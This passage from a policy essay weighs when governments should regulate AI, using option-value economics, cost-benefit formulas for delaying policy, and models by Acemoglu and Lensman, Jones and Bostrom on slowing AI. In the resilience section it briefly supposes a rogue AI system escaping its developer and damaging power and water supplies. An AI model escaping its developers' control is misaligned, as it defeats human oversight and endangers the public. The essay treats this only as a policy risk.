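Anyone who objects to acting now should say what would have to change before acting made sense. The argument that early rules miss the danger meets this requirement, but it no longer applies equally to every risk. The hacking incidents of 2026 have given legislators specific failures to write rules about, such as tests that companies wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. The argument is still fairly strong for biology. The one large laboratory trial found that AI helped novices little, so nobody knows which test score should trigger strict duties. This uncertainty counts against a detailed standard for biological ability, but not against screening DNA orders, which works the same way however the buyer got the idea.

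The complaints about state laws and large companies are still reasons to write a national law with carefully chosen thresholds, and the lack of expertise is still a reason to hire experts before setting standards. The arguments about China and lost medical benefits are strongest against slowing AI, particularly if the United States does so alone and repeatedly. They are much weaker against testing and disclosure.

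The objection about political favoritism is harder to answer, because published criteria and appeals to the courts would reduce the danger that the Center for American Progress described but not remove it. This is a reason to keep any power to block models narrow, whenever it is granted. None of these objections supports a wait of ten years in particular, and most would weaken once legislators improved a bill or regulators gained experience.

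### A course that does not depend on the forecast

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that much of this debate ignores a better option. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the human and organizational obstacles that limit its effects. People who expect superintelligence to overcome those obstacles rate the potential high and the obstacles low. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI executives in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from disruption rate the potential low and the obstacles high.

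Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They still expect slow adoption to determine how quickly AI affects society, but they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They therefore want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI.

Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while skeptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptics about the trials but ask how to make them faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. Amodei recommends much the same reform even though he expects AI to advance much faster than they do, which suggests that people can agree on what to do without first agreeing on the forecast.

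The announcement is a research agenda for a new organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, so it does not yet offer tested policies. But others have started on parts of the problem. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks, and proposes a resilience agenda for them. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026) in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. But relying on that money would let a body tied to one AI company choose which public defenses to build.

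A measure is worth starting under any forecast if it would help against early AI danger and would still be useful if AI progressed slowly or proved safe. The table lists some candidates.

| Measure | If serious danger comes by 2030 | If it comes after 2050 or never |
|---|---|---|
| Disease monitoring and protective equipment | Limits an engineered outbreak | Limits natural outbreaks |
| Manual backups for power and water systems | Keep services running during an AI-led attack | Keep services running after storms and ordinary hacking |
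| Government staff who can test AI | Can judge dangerous models | Can check the AI that agencies buy |
| Reporting of serious AI incidents | Gives early warning of loss of control | Helps companies avoid ordinary failures |
| Faster methods of drug testing | Bring treatments to patients sooner in an outbreak | Bring ordinary medicines to patients sooner |

These measures cost money that could be spent on other things, and the costs recur because masks expire and backup systems need maintenance. A short timeline to AGI justifies spending more and starting sooner. But someone who thinks AGI is forty years away still has good reasons to support a modest version of each measure, and the objections about China and startups barely apply to such measures.

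Resilience works better against some dangers than others. It suits biological misuse, because masks and disease monitoring work whichever model an attacker used. It could also limit the damage a rogue AI system did to power and water supplies, but it would do little to stop the system from escaping its developer. Government staff could help prevent an escape only if the law let them into the company, so the third course still needs a binding rule for this danger.

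## Calculating when waiting is worth its risk

Masks and disease monitoring are useful even if AI never becomes dangerous. A requirement to test AI models is harder to judge, because it costs money every year and might be unnecessary or badly designed. Whether to start it now depends on whether the harm it could prevent outweighs what a government would save and learn by waiting.

### Option value

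Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later *option value*. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about land. Someone who builds on a wilderness cannot restore it, so there is value in learning more about what the land is worth before deciding whether to build. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in a 1994 book, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proved that the two ideas are mathematically the same.

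Fisher illustrates the business case with a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose it costs $1,000 to build and a widget sells for $100 this year. From next year, the price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now gives an expected profit of $100. An owner who waits a year can choose to build only if the price has risen, which gives a 50% chance of a $650 profit. That chance is worth about $295 today, so the option to wait adds about $195.

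The gain comes entirely from learning the price. If the owner still didn't know it after a year, waiting would merely postpone the $100 profit and reduce its present value to $91. For land that nobody has yet built on, the value of learning before choosing is

E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁])

where *B*₀ is the future benefit of preserving the land, *B*₁ is the future benefit of building on it, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term lets the owner choose after learning, while the second makes the owner choose using averages. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

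Opponents of early AI laws use the same theory. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Value of Waiting* treats a regulator's unused authority as an option, so a new rule has to be worth more than the flexibility it gives up. That matters when a law is hard to repeal, or when companies cannot recover what they spent complying with it. The OECD mentions fishing fleets as an example of an investment that is hard to put to another use. Leaving the rules unsettled has drawbacks too. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

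When harm is irreversible, acting early preserves options that waiting would lose. A government cannot bring back people who died in an epidemic or recall an open-weight model. Option value therefore favors whichever choice is easier to undo, which isn't always delay. If a reporting duty expires after three years, passing it is probably easier to undo than waiting.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption only partly fits AI, because policy affects what we learn. A disclosure law would sooner bring out some of the most useful evidence, which is held inside companies, but strict rules could prevent the ordinary use that produces other useful evidence. *Radical Optionality* therefore recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building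 the government's knowledge and its capacity to regulate. Bullock (2026) presents this approach as an alternative both to leaving AI companies alone and to making them prove their systems are safe first.

### A model of policy delay

Suppose a government can start a policy now or wait *w* years. Let *H* be the expected harm each year without the policy, *r* the share of that harm the policy removes, and *c* its annual cost. Let *g* be the total gain from the better design that waiting makes possible. Waiting is worth it when

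*wc* + *g* > *wrH*

The left side is the money saved plus the improvement in design, and the right side is the harm the policy would have prevented during the delay. This version leaves out interest and assumes the policy works immediately.

Righetti estimated that AI able to coach science graduates through making and using a virus would add about $100 billion a year in expected harm. A policy that removed half of that harm would be worth $50 billion a year, and one that removed a tenth would be worth $10 billion. If the policy costs $5 billion a year, about 5% of the roughly $100 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic together passed in July, waiting ten years saves $50 billion but allows $500 billion of preventable harm in the first case and $100 billion in the second. To justify the wait, a better policy design would have to be worth more than $450 billion in the first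 case or $50 billion in the second.

*g* is easy to overestimate, because a government that started early could amend its law later. Only the improvements that an early law would have blocked should count toward *g*. Suppose ten years of evidence would let legislators write a law that removed 60% of the harm instead of 50%, an improvement worth $10 billion a year, or $200 billion over the next 20 years. If there is a one-in-four chance that the early law would be too entrenched to fix, *g* is $50 billion.

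### Including the chance that the danger exists

Righetti's $100 billion applies only if AI has crossed his thresholds. Let *p* be the average chance, over the years of waiting, that it has. The expected harm is then *pH*, and the two choices are equally good when

*p* = (*c* + *g*/*w*) / (*rH*)

The table gives this probability for a ten-year wait with *H* at $100 billion. If the true chance is higher, starting now is better.

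| Annual cost | Gain from better design | Policy removes half the harm | Policy removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | none | 2% | 10% |
| $1 billion | $50 billion | 12% | 60% |
| $5 billion | none | 10% | 50% |
| $5 billion | $50 billion | 20% | 100% |
| $20 billion | none | 40% | waiting is always better |
| $20 billion | $50 billion | 50% | waiting is always better |

Cheap, effective policies are therefore worth starting even if the danger probably won't appear within ten years, but expensive policies that remove little of the harm aren't, even if the danger is already here.

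In practice the chance would change from year to year. Suppose it starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points a year, reaching 50% in the tenth year and averaging 27.5% over the decade. Suppose also that waiting would not improve the policy's design. A policy that costs $5 billion a year and removes half the harm would then prevent about $138 billion of harm over the decade for $50 billion, so it should start now. If it removes only a tenth of the harm, it would prevent about $28 billion, so waiting is better.

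Lead time strengthens the case for starting now. If the policy takes three years to work, a ten-year wait removes its protection from years 4 to 13 instead of years 1 to 10. If the chance keeps rising at the same rate, it averages 42.5% over those years, and the harm prevented rises to about $213 billion for the stronger policy and $43 billion for the weaker one. The weaker policy is still not quite worth starting now. It begins to pay for itself when the chance passes 50%, after year 10, so a government should start work on it around year 7.

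A government could also wait for a warning, such as a laboratory trial showing that AI had crossed the thresholds. It would save *c* every year until then, but people would be unprotected for the lead time, *L*, after the warning came. Ignoring interest, it is better to have the policy ready in advance if the chance of a warning each year is greater than

*c* / (*LrH*)

With the $5 billion policy and a three-year lead time, this threshold is about 3% a year if the policy removes half the harm and 17% if it removes a tenth. In the example above, the chance is about 5% a year, so the government should prepare the stronger policy now and wait for a warning before starting the weaker one. The formula assumes the warning is immediate and unmistakable, but Active Site's trial took almost eight months to produce an ambiguous result.

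### Economic models of slowing AI

Related papers study how quickly society should develop or adopt a dangerous technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models industries that can each keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, with damage proportional to its capability at that point, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

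In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, arrives after 20 years on average. Its damage is one to five times an affected industry's output, and half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it. The best plan is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

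In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should generally spread more slowly, because faster growth also increases the damage from a disaster, and a short delay matters less when the eventual benefits are so large. It should spread faster in industries where the damage would be smaller than what the new technology produces. Without regulation, companies generally adopt too fast because they pay for only part of the damage. Taxes on use can correct this, and temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous industries can help.

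In their example, ten years in which nothing goes wrong lower the chance of a disaster only from 20% to about 13%, so a government that simply waited and watched would learn little.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster growth against the risk of human extinction. In its first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone each year people use it. The best choice depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, under another common assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not start using AI under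 either assumption.

Jones then considers a one-time risk. If extra income matters less as people get richer, society should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for lasting 10% growth. Even infinite income would raise the limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit with 10% growth would be 29%. Longer life raises the limit more than income does because it directly offsets the risk of death, while people can run out of useful things to buy.

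Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on this benefit and counts only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch it now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

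When people can also choose the date, waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk while people continue to die of other causes. In Bostrom's basic version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*)

where *m*₀ is today's death rate of 1 in 40 a year, *m*₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and *s* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *s* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is below about 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, that means waiting eight months. Starting from 50%, it means waiting a little over nine years.

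In the more detailed versions of Bostrom's model, the best strategy is usually to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, because safety researchers can learn most from a finished system. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads this as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

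These models are also sensitive to small changes. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that, because of an error, the code had missed some cases in which pausing was best.

### Why these models do not settle policy delay

All three models treat the speed of AI as the main choice, but delaying policy may not change that speed. If DNA screening lowers the chance of an epidemic without slowing AI, it improves the outcome in Jones's model, however much people value extra income. It also improves the outcome in Bostrom's model, where a lower risk could justify an earlier launch. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that faster adoption may become the best choice if regulation prevents misuse. Someone who wants AI's benefits soon therefore has a reason to adopt inexpensive safeguards early.

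The models disagree more about rules that slow AI, but a government that wants the short, late pause Bostrom favors would still need to prepare for it. It would need people who could test a finished system and the authority to act on their findings. Bostrom writes that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results. If a government postponed all this work until 2036, an advanced system could be ready for launch before the government had any way to judge it.

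None of the models includes a legislature that writes a poor law, a country that refuses to cooperate, or a company that moves elsewhere. Jones also leaves out safety spending and the option of waiting until the risk falls.

### Uncertainty about the size of the harm

The calculations about delaying policy depend on Righetti's estimate of *H*, which could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. His 90% range for deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, or roughly $10 billion to $2.5 trillion. A $5 billion policy that removes half the harm breaks even at the low end only if the danger is certain to exist, and at the high end if the chance that it exists is 0.4%. The median reviewer's figures imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year, half Righetti's central estimate. Using that lower figure raises the break-even chance from 10% to 20%.

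The result also depends on whose losses a government counts. An epidemic would spread across borders, and the United States has about 4% of the world's people. If deaths were spread evenly, its share of the $100 billion would be about $4 billion a year. Preventing half of that would be worth $2 billion to Americans, less than the policy's $5 billion cost. The policy still makes sense if the government values foreign lives or if other countries share the cost. The United States therefore has good reason to seek an agreement on screening, though little reason to wait for one if a cheaper domestic version would pay for itself.

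A few enormous disasters could account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that 99 of every 100 AI-assisted epidemics would kill one million people each and the other would kill one billion. The average would be about 11 million deaths per epidemic, and the largest epidemic would cause 91% of all the deaths. Leaving it out would make *H* about one-eleventh as large.

A heavy tail makes early action more valuable only if the policy works against the worst cases. Screening that stops amateurs but not a skilled group might prevent most attacks while removing little of the expected harm. Enough protective equipment would help against both. Dollar values also lose much of their meaning for the largest disasters. At about $8 million per life, a billion deaths would equal roughly 70 times the world's annual output, which no society could spend on prevention.

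### Future generations

Righetti's figure covers only people who would die in an epidemic, while extinction would also prevent later generations from existing. In Jones's model, giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk when AI does not lengthen lives. If AI makes income infinite and the benefit of income fades at the first of his faster rates, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI halves the death rate, giving future people more weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too.

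That last figure is a poor guide to whether to delay AI, because Jones compares using AI with never using it. Refusing the risk then means that no later generation gets the longer lives, whereas a pause would only postpone them. If humanity could otherwise last another 10,000 years, a one-year delay would take up about 0.01% of that time, so reducing the chance of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points would make up for it. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays can be justified in principle if they make extinction less likely.

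His 2026 paper leaves out future generations. In a reply to critics, he called its approach one possible part of a more complex moral view. He also accepted that existing people care about their children and about whether the world ends, which a count of their own years of life does not capture. The best date differs even among people now alive, because someone who is old or seriously ill has more reason to want superintelligence soon than a healthy young person does.

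### Useless and harmful rules

If a rule does nothing, *r* is zero and waiting is always better. If a rule does harm, for instance by delaying work on vaccines, *r* is negative. Suppose a proposed law has a 50% chance of removing half the harm, a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of increasing the harm by a tenth. On average it removes 23% of the harm, so at a cost of $5 billion a year it is worth starting if the chance that the danger exists is above about 22%. In the rising-risk example, starting the law is still better than waiting, but by much less than if it were certain to work.

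Being able to repeal a law limits this risk. If officials can tell within two years that the law does nothing, they can end it after spending $10 billion. An expiry date and a requirement to measure its results would make this easier, and could justify trying a measure that probably won't work.

The largest possible harm comes from slowing useful AI. If AI-designed medicine would eventually prevent one in ten deaths, delaying it by one day would result in about 16,000 more deaths. A policy that prevented half of the extra deaths Righetti estimates would save 6,000 lives a year, or 60,000 over ten years if the danger existed throughout. A four-day delay in the medicine would result in more deaths than the policy prevented in those ten years. A rule aimed only at this biological danger should therefore, like DNA screening, avoid slowing AI in general.

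The comparison changes if slowing AI also reduces the risk of extinction. The six million lives lost to a one-year delay in the medicine are about 0.07% of the world's population. The delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.07 percentage points, even without counting future generations. This counts all deaths equally, although most of the people the medicine would save are probably old. Nobody can yet measure whether a particular slowdown would reduce the risk by that much, or increase it by moving development to less careful companies or countries.
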